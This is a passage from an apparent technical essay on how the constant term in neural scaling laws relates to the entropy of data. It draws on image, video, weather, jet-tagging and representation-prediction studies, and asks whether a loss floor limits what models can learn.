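The bend in step 3 is the only evidence about the constant, and it can be very slight over a short range of x. For example, two made-up laws with different constants, 0.40 + 0.40x^(−0.30) and 0.20 + 0.60x^(−0.176), can be hard to tell apart over such a range.

| Relative compute x | Loss under law A (floor 0.40) | Loss under law B (floor 0.20) |
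|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3.2 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10,000 | 0.425 | 0.319 |

When the largest run has ten times the compute of the smallest, telling the two laws apart requires detecting a 1% difference in the middle of the range, even though one floor is twice the other. The estimate is much more reliable when the runs span many factors of ten in compute and most of the reducible loss is already gone in the largest models.

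### When the constant equals the entropy

Henighan and colleagues introduced the interpretation of L∞ as entropy for images, video and other data. They used nearly the same transformer architecture for every kind of data, with models starting at about ten thousand parameters, and made two main fits for each. In the first, they fitted loss against model size, training each model as close to convergence as was practical. In the second, they fitted the best loss that any model reached at each compute budget, counting compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. They trust the compute fits more because their largest models had not fully converged.

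The loss that a fitted scaling law approaches can be interpreted as the entropy of the data only if the amount of data goes to infinity first, and model size and compute afterwards. With the order reversed, an enormous model could memorise a finite dataset, and its loss on new examples would stop falling, or even rise, while still well above the entropy. With unlimited data, the model can't memorise the dataset, so only its own limitations keep it from matching the true distribution. The interpretation also assumes that an infinitely large transformer can represent that distribution exactly, that training finds the right parameters, and that the measured trend continues far beyond the largest model trained.

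For small images, Henighan and colleagues fitted the loss against dataset size as well as compute. A model partway through its first pass over the data cannot do better than one fully trained on the examples seen so far, so the compute curve should never fall below the dataset curve. When they extended both power laws, it did, which means at least one of the trends cannot continue. They suspect that larger models learn so efficiently that the compute curve eventually bends and joins the dataset curve, but they did not test this. The constant terms from the two fits, which estimate the entropy floor, differed by about 0.5%, or 3 nats per image at 8 pixels a side and 10 nats at 16 pixels.

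### The fitted constants

The table gives both constants in nats per predicted value. The last two columns apply the model-size formula to a model with a billion parameters.

| Data | Predicted values per item | Constant from model size | Constant from compute | Reducible loss per value | Reducible loss per item (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 pixels a side | 192 | 3.12 | 3.13 | 0.020 | 3.8 |
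| Images, 16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Images, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.20 | 2.21 | 0.116 | 356 |
| Video, 16 frames | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.086 | 354 |
| Language | – | none | none | – | – |

The 8×8-pixel images are the best case. Each has 64 pixels with three colour values, so the model makes 192 predictions per image. At a billion parameters, the fitted reducible loss is (80/10⁹)^0.24, or 0.020 nats per value, which is about 4 nats per image out of a total loss of roughly 600. This small share supports Henighan and colleagues' description of such models as nearly perfect. However, the 4-nat estimate is uncertain because their dataset and compute fits give floors that differ by 3 nats per image. Raising the floor by that much would leave a reducible loss of about 1 nat.

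For images 32 pixels on a side, a model of the same size leaves about 356 nats per image. The exponent for model size is only 0.13, so halving that figure would take about 200 times as many parameters.

Henighan and colleagues chose a thousand test images at random, and the loss on nearly every one also followed its own power law plus a constant. The constant for each image estimates the negative logarithm of that image's true probability, and the entropy is the average of this quantity over all images. As models grew, the loss improved least on images with plain backgrounds and most on colourful scenes with people or crowds.

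### Video as a stream of codes

The video data consisted of about 700,000 clips totalling 100 hours, with frames shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Henighan and colleagues trained on the output of a separate network, a VQ-VAE, which replaced each frame's pixels with 256 codes, each chosen from 4,096 learned patterns. A code can carry at most 12 bits, so a frame carries at most 3,072 bits, compared with 98,304 bits for its raw colour values.

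The codes discard some of the fine detail, including part of the sensor noise, so the fitted constant of about 1 nat per code does not directly measure the entropy of the original footage. The effect is large in still images. A 64×64 image stored as 256 codes had a fitted floor of 1,047 nats, while a 32×32 image stored as raw colour values had a floor of 6,806 nats, despite having a quarter as many pixels.

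Video codes were also much more predictable than still-image codes. With the same encoder, the constant was about 4 nats per code for still images and 1 nat for video. Most of this drop presumably comes from the earlier frames, which the model can use as inputs, although the two datasets also differ. The first frame of each clip had a much higher loss than the rest, and the loss per frame fell towards a constant as the number of earlier frames grew.

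The uncertainty in the constant matters more for video than for small images. At a billion parameters, the model-size formula gives a total loss of 1.10 nats per code. The reducible loss is about 0.09 if the floor is 1.01, or 0.15 if the floor is 0.95, the constant from the compute fit. The 0.06 gap between the two constants is two-thirds of the smaller estimate of reducible loss. Over a whole clip, the two estimates of reducible loss are about 350 and 600 nats.

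Henighan and colleagues also forecast that predicting the sixteenth frame to within a few nats of its floor would take about 10¹³ parameters. That forecast depends on the constant used as the floor too. The reducible loss is so small at that point that a small change in the constant would change the model size considerably.

### Why language gave no constant

For language, Henighan and colleagues found that a power law with no constant term fitted results from GPT-3 and earlier models. Its exponent for model size is 0.070, so a tenfold larger model lowers the loss by only 15%. Under this formula, the loss reaches 1 nat per token at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters and keeps falling towards zero. Text has some entropy, so the formula must eventually fail. The models were too far from the entropy floor for the loss curve to bend visibly, and Henighan and colleagues concluded that they could not yet estimate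 the entropy of language.

Subtracting one loss from another on the same data can be more precise than fitting a constant. Henighan and colleagues measured how much a caption reveals about a 32-pixel image by comparing the image loss with the true caption and with a blank one. The difference was about 8 nats for their billion-parameter models. The two constants fitted for captioned images were 2.0 and 1.93 nats per value, a gap of about 215 nats per image, so comparing fitted constants could not have detected an effect of 8 nats. A model that had never seen a blank caption handled it badly, which doubled the apparent information, so the researchers first trained the models further on a mixture of captioned and uncaptioned images.

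### Video scaling since 2020

Later work has measured how video models improve with scale but has added little about the entropy of video. In *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on more than a trillion visual tokens to predict the next one, much as Henighan's group had. Loss fell along curves similar in shape to those of language models, though at a different rate. Such curves are hard to extrapolate to a floor, for the same reason as with GPT-3.

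In 2026, researchers have mostly scaled models that combine vision with language. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) cites a finding from this work that the optimal amount of training data grows faster with compute for vision than for language. This finding concerns how to allocate compute and doesn't depend on the entropy floor for either vision or language.

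Most modern video generators are diffusion models. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, 2025) confirmed that the loss of these models also follows predictable trends with model size and compute, and used the trends to choose training settings. A constant fitted to this loss would not be an entropy, because diffusion models do not train on log loss.

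During training, the network receives a clip X with added random noise and predicts X or, equivalently, the noise. Its loss is the squared error averaged over many noise levels. Even a perfect network makes errors, as with the noisy photographs in the section on instrument noise, so each noise level has its own squared-error floor.

These floors do contain the entropy. Let γ be the signal-to-noise ratio, and let m(γ) be the smallest possible total squared error in recovering X at that ratio. A theorem in information theory says that, if X takes one of a finite number of values,

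H(X) = ½ ∫ m(γ) dγ,

with the integral running from γ = 0 to infinity and the result in nats. Recovering the entropy takes the error at every noise level, with equal weight for equal steps in γ. The usual training loss weights the noise levels differently, often to improve how the samples look. Its constant is some other average of the squared-error floors, and nobody can convert that single number into nats.

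Many video generators also work on a compressed version of the clip, made of continuous numbers whose entropy depends on their units. A researcher can obtain an upper bound on the model's log loss by evaluating it with the correct weights, but has to compute this bound separately from the training loss.

### How the exponent depends on the constant

Chen and colleagues tested how far an assumed constant affects the rest of a fit. They compared two designs for models that read images and text, one with a pretrained image encoder and one that feeds patches of raw pixels straight into the language model. The loss on the image task covers only the text tokens, so its floor is the uncertainty of the text given the image, not of the image itself.

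The researchers fitted six measurements of each design on the image task, taken at budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations. They used one constant for both designs, since both predict the same words from the same pictures, and the fit gave 0.403 nats per token. They call the shared constant "a structural assumption" and do not claim to have measured the true floor. Separate constants would also have fitted the data, but might only have absorbed differences at the scales tested.

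They then fixed the constant at values from 5% to 145% of the fitted one and refitted everything else.

| Assumed constant | What happened to the fit |
|---|---|
| Within 10% of the fitted value | The squared error of the fit rose by at most 27%. The exponents of the two designs stayed 0.077 to 0.078 apart. |
| 5% of the fitted value | The exponent of the design with an encoder fell from 0.300 to 0.144. |

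Halving the reducible loss takes about 10 times the compute if the exponent is 0.30, and about 120 times if it is 0.144. However, the reducible loss is also much larger when the assumed floor is close to zero, so the two forecasts of total loss can agree for a while.

The comparison between the designs was less sensitive to the constant than either exponent was. The design without an encoder improved faster at every constant Chen and colleagues tried. Its loss started higher, but the fitted laws predict that it catches up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Changing the constant by 10% in either direction put that point between 4.8 × 10²¹ and 9.0 × 10²¹.

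Accurate short-range forecasts do not determine the constant either. Chen and colleagues fitted the laws to the four smallest budgets on the image task and predicted the loss at 2.5 times the largest of these, with errors of 0.01% for one design and 2.2% for the other. Laws A and B in the earlier example would both pass a test like that, because their predictions differ clearly only at much larger scales.

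### An exponent that is probably too small

Leaving out the constant amounts to assuming that the floor is zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* for neural networks that compress photographs. They trained five models with 68.5 million to 1 billion parameters and tested them on 24 standard images. For the same accuracy, the smallest model used 15% fewer bits than a conventional codec, and the largest used 24% fewer.

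The fitted law was L = 0.7172 N^(−0.0147), with N in billions of parameters. Making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by 3.3%. Halving the loss would take about 3 × 10²⁰ times as many parameters, which suggests that something is missing from the formula.

Li and colleagues write the scaling law with a term, L∞, that they say stands for the entropy. They then fit the law without that term, and describe this as fitting the reducible loss after normalising out the floor. But they fit the total loss without subtracting anything. If the floor were 0.65 (an illustrative figure), the reducible loss would have fallen from 0.096 to 0.067 between the smallest and largest models, and the exponent would be about 0.13, nine times the published one.

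The published law may still forecast the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model quite well, but it can't be used to determine how much further compression could go. The loss also combines the number of bits with a penalty for errors in the reconstructed picture, so even the correct constant would give the best possible trade-off between file size and accuracy, not the entropy of photographs.

### Weather models that missed their projected loss

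Weather scaling runs use squared error, so their loss floor is the conditional variance of the next weather map given the current one. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) trained simple transformers on ERA5 to predict 71 variables six hours ahead. The models had 0.7 million to 457 million parameters and used 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations in training.

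To save compute, they trained each model once at a constant learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the parameters). Whenever the run neared a budget they wanted to measure, they lowered the rate to zero over the last 5% of the steps and recorded the loss. They then resumed from the point before the reduction and trained towards the next budget.

The best loss at each compute budget C scaled as C^(−0.217), so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 39%. The fit had no constant term for irreducible loss. Subramanian and colleagues then tested the law at 5 and 37.5 times the largest budget in the fit, with models of 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters. Both models had a higher loss than projected.

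Validation loss for the 385-million-parameter model and the larger one, measured on weather from a year outside the training data, levelled off near 0.005. One of the best models at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations had a loss of 0.0068. Extending the power law from that point gives rough projections of 0.0041 for the 385-million-parameter model and 0.0027 for the larger one, so the largest model's final loss was nearly twice its projected loss.

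Fitting a power law plus a constant to these results would probably give a floor a little below 0.005. Subramanian and colleagues think a shortage of data is the more likely cause. Their training set had about 333,000 hourly weather maps, from 1979 to 2016. The 385-million-parameter model made about 6 passes through them, and the 1.24-billion-parameter model about 14. In the smaller runs, training loss and validation loss stayed close together. In the two extended runs, training loss came close to the projected values but validation loss stopped improving, the usual sign of overfitting.

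They also retrained the largest model with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising. The gap between training and validation loss shrank, but validation loss levelled off at about 0.006, slightly worse than before. They stopped the run early and say better training settings might have helped.

These runs take the limits in the wrong order for an entropy estimate, because model size and compute grew while the dataset stayed fixed. Nobody can collect another forty years of recent weather. The plateau is therefore an upper limit on the floor, though it could lie close to it. The gap between training loss and loss on new weather would appear in either case, because a model with nothing left to learn about new weather would also go on memorising its training maps. Training the 1.24-billion-parameter model on half the years would help to show whether limited data causes the plateau.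 If the plateau rose a lot with less data, more data would probably lower it.

The variables improved at different rates. Pressure and geopotential (closely related to the height of a pressure level) improved fastest, with exponents of about 0.39 to 0.43. Wind and temperature had exponents of about 0.25, and humidity mostly about 0.20. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because pressure patterns are smoother and humidity has more fine structure, but they did not establish the cause. A higher floor for humidity would produce the same pattern, because fitting without a constant term makes a floor look like slow improvement. The published exponents therefore can't show whether a variable improved slowly because it is hard to learn or because its floor is high.

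### Five architectures on the same data

If the constant term in a scaling law measures a property of the data, it should be the same for every architecture that can fit the data well. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of five weather models on the same ERA5 variables and scored them all with the same validation loss, so their results could be used to test this.

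They fitted pure power laws, which have no constant term to compare, and reported how quickly each model's loss fell as it processed more data.

| Model | Exponent for data | Loss after ten times the data, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 31% |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 35% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 37% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 44% |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 46% |

Ranking the models by exponent gave a different order from ranking them by loss. GraphCast had the lowest loss after 30 terabytes of training data, but Aurora's was lower by 100 terabytes. Yu and colleagues treat the exponent as the better guide to a model's long-term potential. That would be right if the power laws continued, but all five models must eventually improve more slowly as they approach the same floor, and the model that improves fastest early on may not end up closest to it.

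Their "data" is also the total a model has processed, including repeats if training goes over the archive more than once. A power law in that quantity describes progress through training, not the effect of a larger archive. Subramanian and colleagues put the largest budgets in this study at about 10¹⁸ operations, one-sixtieth of the top of their own fitted range. At such budgets the losses are probably too high for a floor to show.

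Yu and colleagues advise developers with a fixed budget to put more of it into training data than into larger models. This advice needs a caveat at higher budgets, where the runs saturated, because the extra data soon consists of weather maps the model has already seen.

### Fits at longer lead times

A model's usefulness depends on forecasts several days ahead, and a scaling law fitted to six-hour errors may not hold at those lead times. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) reused the architecture and training design of Subramanian's group and ran the models on their own output to forecast up to ten days ahead. For each of the 71 variables at each lead time, they fitted a straight line to log error against log model size, data or compute. The slope is the scaling exponent, and R² measures how well a power law fits the results.

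With all variables pooled, scaling could appear to work well even when forecasts of many individual variables got worse at long lead times. Kiefer and colleagues also found that errors grew differently across variables. For many variables, the error grew fastest on the first day. For geopotential, growth sped up at first and slowed only in the second half of the forecast, so no single formula for error against lead time will suit every variable.

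Theory predicts that pure power laws fail at long lead times, because the floor rises towards the variance of the historical record. At the thermometer station from the first section, for example, the best possible one-day forecast has a squared error only 8% lower than always predicting the long-run average. Fitting log error against log compute there would give an exponent near zero, however good the model is.

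But a low exponent or a poor fit at day ten doesn't measure the floor. The models were trained on single six-hour steps, and running them for 40 steps adds errors that other training methods can reduce. To estimate the floor at ten days, researchers would need to fit a separate constant for each lead time, using models trained for that lead time and enough data that overfitting doesn't distort the fit.

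### Constants where the true floor is zero

The best check on a fitted constant is a task whose floor we already know. In mathematics problems, the question determines the answer, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Henighan and colleagues trained models on automatically generated problems and tested them on harder ones. Fitting the loss against model size gave a constant of 0.28 nats per character, and fitting it against compute gave 0.14.

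Neither value can be the entropy, because the harder problems came from outside the training distribution and even a model with zero training loss could get them wrong. The constant here measures a failure to generalise. The researchers add that the weight decay they used in training may have distorted the compute fit, which might explain part of the twofold difference between the constants.

Sparse autoencoders are a second case. These networks reconstruct each internal activation of a language model by combining a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. The input and the target are the same, so the conditional entropy is zero, and a large enough dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore expected the loss to have no irreducible term, but their formula fit substantially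 worse without one.

They do not fully understand why. They hypothesize that activations contain a mixture of components, some highly structured and some close to random noise. In a test on pure Gaussian noise, the loss fell far more slowly as the dictionary grew than it did on real activations. A loss that falls that slowly looks constant over any range of dictionary sizes that researchers can feasibly train.

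This could happen with physical data too. If a weather archive contains some patterns that models learn quickly and others that they learn extremely slowly, the fitted constant will include the reducible loss from the slow patterns, so the fitted floor will be too high. A fitted constant can even be impossibly high, like the floors fitted to the hospital data in the section on instrument noise.

### Particle jets and the best possible classifier

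Classifying jets in particle physics is a more realistic test. When protons collide at high energy, the quarks and other particles produced quickly turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. A detector records the particles in a jet, and a classifier infers what started it. The floor on the classifier's log loss is the uncertainty about the jet's origin that remains once the recorded particles are known.

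In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to classifiers trained on simulated jets and found a performance limit that the classifiers approached steadily as compute increased. Giving the classifiers more detailed, lower-level measurements of the particles raised this limit. An entropy floor on the loss should behave this way, since extra inputs can only lower it, but a limit caused by the model could also depend on its inputs.

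A fitted limit alone can't show whether the classifiers are near the true optimum. Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, built data for which they could calculate the optimum:

1. They trained generative models on simulated jets of each type. These models assign an explicit probability to any jet.
2. They drew new, synthetic jets from the generative models. For these jets, the models' probabilities are the true ones by construction.
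3. For each synthetic jet, they divided its probability under one type by its probability under the other. By a standard theorem in statistics, no classifier can beat a threshold on this ratio.
4. They trained leading classifiers on the synthetic jets and compared them with that optimum.

The classifiers fell well short, which suggested considerable room for improvement. A gap like this would not have been visible in a classifier's own scaling curve if the curve had flattened early.

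The method finds the optimum for the synthetic jets, which applies to other jets only if the generative models are faithful. Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, tested this by training generative models on samples from another generative model whose probabilities they could calculate. Models that generate a jet one particle at a time, as a language model generates text, exaggerated the difference between the two types of jet, so the estimated optimum was too good. With a different generative model as the reference, today's classifiers appeared to be close to the limit.

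The same approach would suit weather or video, although the data are far larger. A researcher could train a generative model with explicit probabilities on real data, sample a synthetic archive from it, and calculate the archive's entropy exactly. They could then train new models on the archive, fit a power law plus a constant to their losses, and compare the constant with the true entropy. If the constant were badly wrong, the same fit would be hard to trust on real data. A close match would be encouraging only if the synthetic archive reproduced the slow, fine-scale patterns that models struggle to learn from real data.

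## Does a floor on loss limit what a model can learn or do?

Suppose researchers measured the entropy floor of a video archive exactly, and a large model came within 1% of it. They would need four premises to conclude that the model had learned nearly everything the archive could teach and that its abilities were about to level off.

1. With given inputs, no model's average log loss can go below the floor.
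2. A model whose loss is close to the floor has little left to learn.
3. What a model can do depends on how low its loss is.
4. Nothing the model does can move the floor.

The first premise is true by definition. The other three hold in some cases and fail in others.

A floor on loss limits what a model can do when the task is to guess the outcome itself. If the floor for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.88 bits, then by Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, no predictor with the same inputs can guess right more than 70% of the time. But most useful abilities, such as recognising an object or steering a robot arm, don't require guessing every value in the data.

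### Image recognition after the loss had flattened

Henighan and colleagues tested whether a model stops learning when its loss curve flattens. They started with models trained to predict photographs 32 pixels wide, one colour value at a time. They replaced each model's output layer with a new classifier, then trained the network further to name the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same task without first training them to predict images.

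The curve of prediction loss against model size bends visibly at about 10 million parameters, but classification error keeps falling as a power law far beyond that size. Henighan and colleagues conclude that much of the important information about an image's content lies in the last few bits above the floor.

The sizes make this plausible. By the fitted formula, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the loss from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per colour value, which is about 2%, or roughly 170 nats over the 3,072 values in an image. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes at most 6.9 nats, about a thousandth of the loss on the whole image, so a model could learn to identify the category perfectly with little change in its loss.

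The reverse holds early in the curve, where the loss falls a lot but small models gained almost nothing in classification from first learning to predict pixels. Guessing colour values uniformly gives a loss of 5.5 nats per value, and the same formula gives about 2.6 for a model with 100,000 parameters.

Two things weaken the result. The largest models still had hundreds of nats of reducible loss per image, so the test doesn't show what happens when only a few nats are left. Henighan and colleagues also offer another explanation, that learning to predict pixels mainly prevents overfitting to the labels, and the networks trained on labels alone did overfit. If that explanation is right, the larger models may have done better because of their size rather than because of the last few bits.

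Later work partly confirms the link between loss and ability. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), from Apple, found that lower prediction loss went with higher average accuracy on 15 image-recognition benchmarks, with no sign of levelling off. But *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), which predicted 32×32-pixel images one pixel at a time, found that the best training plan depends on the task. The amount of data had to grow three to five times faster for generating images than for classifying them.

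A model's loss can fall without the model learning anything about the scene. If a model sets the standard deviation of a camera's noise at 12 when it is really 10, correcting that number saves 0.04 bits per pixel, or about 88,000 bits for each frame of 1920 × 1080 video. By comparison, the pedestrian's decision to cross or wait in the earlier example accounted for 1 bit.

### How much there is to learn

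The entropy floor measures how much of the data nobody can predict. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define a quantity for the rest. The predictive information is the mutual information between the past of a series and its future. If S(N) is the entropy of N readings in a row, the information that N past readings carry about the next M is

S(N) + S(M) − S(N + M).

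Now split the entropy into a part that grows in proportion to the number of readings and a remainder:

S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N).

S₀ is the entropy rate, the floor on loss for a predictor that sees the whole past. In the formula for predictive information, the S₀ terms add up to S₀(N + M − N − M), which is zero. Predictive information therefore doesn't depend on the floor, and it approaches S₁(N) as M grows.

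N tosses of a fair coin have exactly N bits of entropy. The entropy per toss, S₀, is 1 bit, the highest possible for a two-way outcome, and the remainder, S₁, is zero. There is nothing to learn, and a model that always outputs 50% already has the lowest possible loss.

A planet observed through an imperfect telescope is different. Six numbers fix its orbit, and each night's reading contains fresh error. Bialek and colleagues show that when K unknown parameters govern the data,

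S₁(N) ≈ (K/2) log₂ N bits.

With K = 6, past observations provide about 30 bits of information about future ones after 1,000 nights and 60 bits after a million, ignoring a constant that depends on what the astronomer knew at the start. If the telescope's error has a standard deviation of 10 recording steps, the noise contributes 5.4 bits a night, or 5,400 bits over 1,000 nights. The 30 bits that describe the orbit are about half a percent of the total.

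Doubling the telescope's error adds 1 bit to the loss floor for each night, but it reduces the astronomer's knowledge of the orbit by only about 6 bits in total, one per parameter.

The orbit also shows that a model whose loss is close to the floor may still have more to learn. After 1,000 nights, the expected excess loss is K/(2N) nats, or 0.004 bits per reading, less than a thousandth of the floor. Four times as many nights would barely lower the loss but would at least halve the error in each of the six numbers. That would noticeably improve a forecast of the planet's position a century ahead.

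Bialek and colleagues demonstrated the same point on three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbours influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, that strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins influenced each other too, and all the strengths changed. The total entropy of a block of spins grew in proportion to its length in every chain, and the three entropy curves looked much alike. What remained after subtracting the proportional part stayed constant in the first chain, grew logarithmically in the second and grew as a power of the length in the third, where longer observation keeps revealing weaker influences.

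Predictive information can also be small when the floor is zero. For example, a noise-free signal that repeats every eight readings is fully predictable once an observer knows its phase, which takes 3 bits to specify.

The measure counts all predictable information equally, whether or not anyone can use it, and Bialek and colleagues leave aside how much computation it takes to find the pattern. A large value means that the data contain a lot to learn, but a particular network may still fail to learn it.

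### Predicting pixels or predicting representations

If most of a video's bits are useless, perhaps a model shouldn't try to predict them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 that models should predict a learned summary of the future instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known system of this kind in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote. They argue that a model trained on pixels has to deal with details such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, when the useful part is the path of a moving object.

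V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, in four steps.

1. Hide some patches of a clip.
2. An encoder network turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the representations of the hidden patches.
4. The loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted representations and those that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip.

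The slowly updated copy prevents a failure called collapse. If the encoder gave every clip the same representation, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, even though the model had learned nothing. A low loss in representation space is therefore not enough to show ability. Because the encoder determines the target, it can also lower the floor.

A model that predicts pixels need not waste much capacity on unpredictable noise. Under log loss, such noise raises every model's loss by the same amount, and a model only has to learn how large the noise is. It is more likely to use capacity on details that are partly predictable but useless, such as the texture of grass.

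The claim is stronger when a network has to reproduce its own input, noise included. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares two training methods in linear models. One reconstructs a noisy sample from an altered copy, and the other gives similar representations to two altered copies of the same sample. Reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant noise is weak, because it depends less on choosing the right alterations, but matching representations is preferable when the noise is strong. Both methods need alterations that resemble the noise closely enough, and more data can't make up for a poor match as it can in training with labeled data.

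*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a toy problem in which networks summarized 20 noisy signals in four numbers. Networks trained to reconstruct the signals did badly, perhaps because they used the four numbers to store noise. But principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which data vary most, separated signal from noise very well. When the noise was strong, its fifth to eighth components did better than the representation-predicting network, although the method does not identify which components contain the signal.

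### Tests on video

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues showed models pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. A model was correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, was correct 98% of the time on one benchmark, but only 66% and 62% on two others. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues caution that this does not mean pixel predictors can't learn physics.

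*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) supports that caution. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a small network, called a probe, to judge from the model's internal activations whether a clip was possible. On the MVP benchmark, the probe had to be right about both clips in a closely matched pair. On IntPhys2, it had to rank both possible clips in a scene above both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six. These are the results for the probe that could compare moments in time.

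| Model | What it learned to predict | MVP pairs correct | IntPhys2 scenes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 95.0% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 94.4% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Representations | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Pixels | 89.9% | 58.8% |
| LTX-Video | Video with noise removed | 83.0% | 48.4% |

The older pixel predictor scored highest on IntPhys2, and the newer, larger versions of V-JEPA were not clearly better than the original. IntPhys2 scores varied by 5 to 12 points between training runs of the probe, so most of the gaps between models on it mean little. The models also learned from different data. Still, the pixel predictors evidently contain a lot of information about what is physically possible. Garrido and colleagues' test may have missed it because, when measured in pixels, errors in texture can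 be much larger than the error from one missing ball.

Predicting representations has a clearer advantage in other comparisons. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared four public video models and found that those trained to predict representations were much more robust to corrupted pixels and more sensitive to whether a clip ran forwards or backwards.

Assran and colleagues also tested planning on real robot arms. They trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, gave it a picture of the goal, and searched for the actions whose predicted result was closest to the goal in representation space. In ten attempts with each object, the robot picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 50% of the time. With Cosmos, a video generator adapted to the same robot, it never succeeded with either. But Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with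 16 seconds for their predictor, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. Cosmos also works on a compressed version of the video rather than on raw pixels, so the test is better evidence of how much computation video generation takes than of what a model can learn by predicting pixels.

Video generators have had successes too. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) argues from demonstrations that Veo 3, Google's video generator, can solve tasks without task-specific training. The paper concedes that some solutions probably come from the language model that rewrites the system's prompts. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) notes that several recent robot systems start from pretrained video generators. In work on one of these systems, FastWAM, researchers found that learning to predict future video can improve a robot's behaviour even if it makes no such predictions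 while operating.

When a model predicts representations, no later step can recover what the encoder has dropped. The exact position of each leaf on a tree may be useless to a robot arm, but a small drone could use moving leaves to detect a gust. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes more generally that good prediction in representation space does not guarantee that the representation keeps the distinctions an agent needs to reach its goals. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) adds that models that predict representations produce no picture for people or ordinary software to inspect.

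On this evidence, predicting every pixel is probably an inefficient way to learn some abilities, but none of the experiments showed an ability that pixel prediction could not teach.

### Averages and probabilities outlast single forecasts

Bialek and colleagues remark that we may be able to predict the chance of rain next week even when we can't extrapolate the temperature. The logistic map from the section on chaos is an extreme case. Knowing the starting value to ten decimal places doesn't help predict the state 1,000 steps later. But in the long run the map spends about 20.5% of its time below 0.1, and for most starting points the average of the next 10,000 values will be within about 0.004 of 0.5. Anyone who knows the rule can forecast both without measuring anything.

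Climate forecasts are similar. At the thermometer station, where the temperature has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, the best forecast for a single hour ten years from now has a typical error of 5 °C. By the same formulas, the typical error for that whole year's average is only 0.33 °C, because warm and cool spells largely cancel.

Suppose that a change in the atmosphere's composition warms the station by 2 °C. That is six times the typical error in the yearly average, so it is easy to detect. The share of hours above 30 °C rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. But ignoring the warming would add only 0.12 bits per reading to a model's loss, on top of a floor of 4.4 bits. The log loss of hourly forecasts is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned about climate.

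Ensemble forecasts give probabilities at shorter range. A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting states, and if it rains in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. Small shifts in probability can be worth money even when the outcome stays uncertain.

How much a reduction in loss is worth depends on the decision the forecast informs. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, that rain costs a builder £400 if the site is uncovered, and that covering the site costs £100. Without a forecast, the builder's best choice is never to cover it, which loses £80 a day on average. Suppose that a long-range ensemble then gives an accurate 10% chance of rain on half the days and 30% on the others. The floor falls only from 0.72 to 0.68 bits, but the builder now covers the site on the 30% days, and the average daily cost drops to £70. If covering cost £200 instead,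 the same forecast would be worth nothing, because a 30% chance of rain would not justify covering the site.

### An agent can move its own floor

A model trained on an archive can't change its inputs, but an agent with sensors often can. It can measure more precisely, or observe for longer, as with the second photograph of the pendulum. A robot that can't see a ball behind a sofa can walk round and look. In a chaotic system, the reliable forecast lengthens only slowly as the starting measurement improves, but an agent that keeps measuring has to forecast only as far as its next reading.

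An agent can also intervene in a system to make it easier to predict. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is far easier to predict a month ahead than the temperature outside, because the heating cancels most disturbances soon after they appear.

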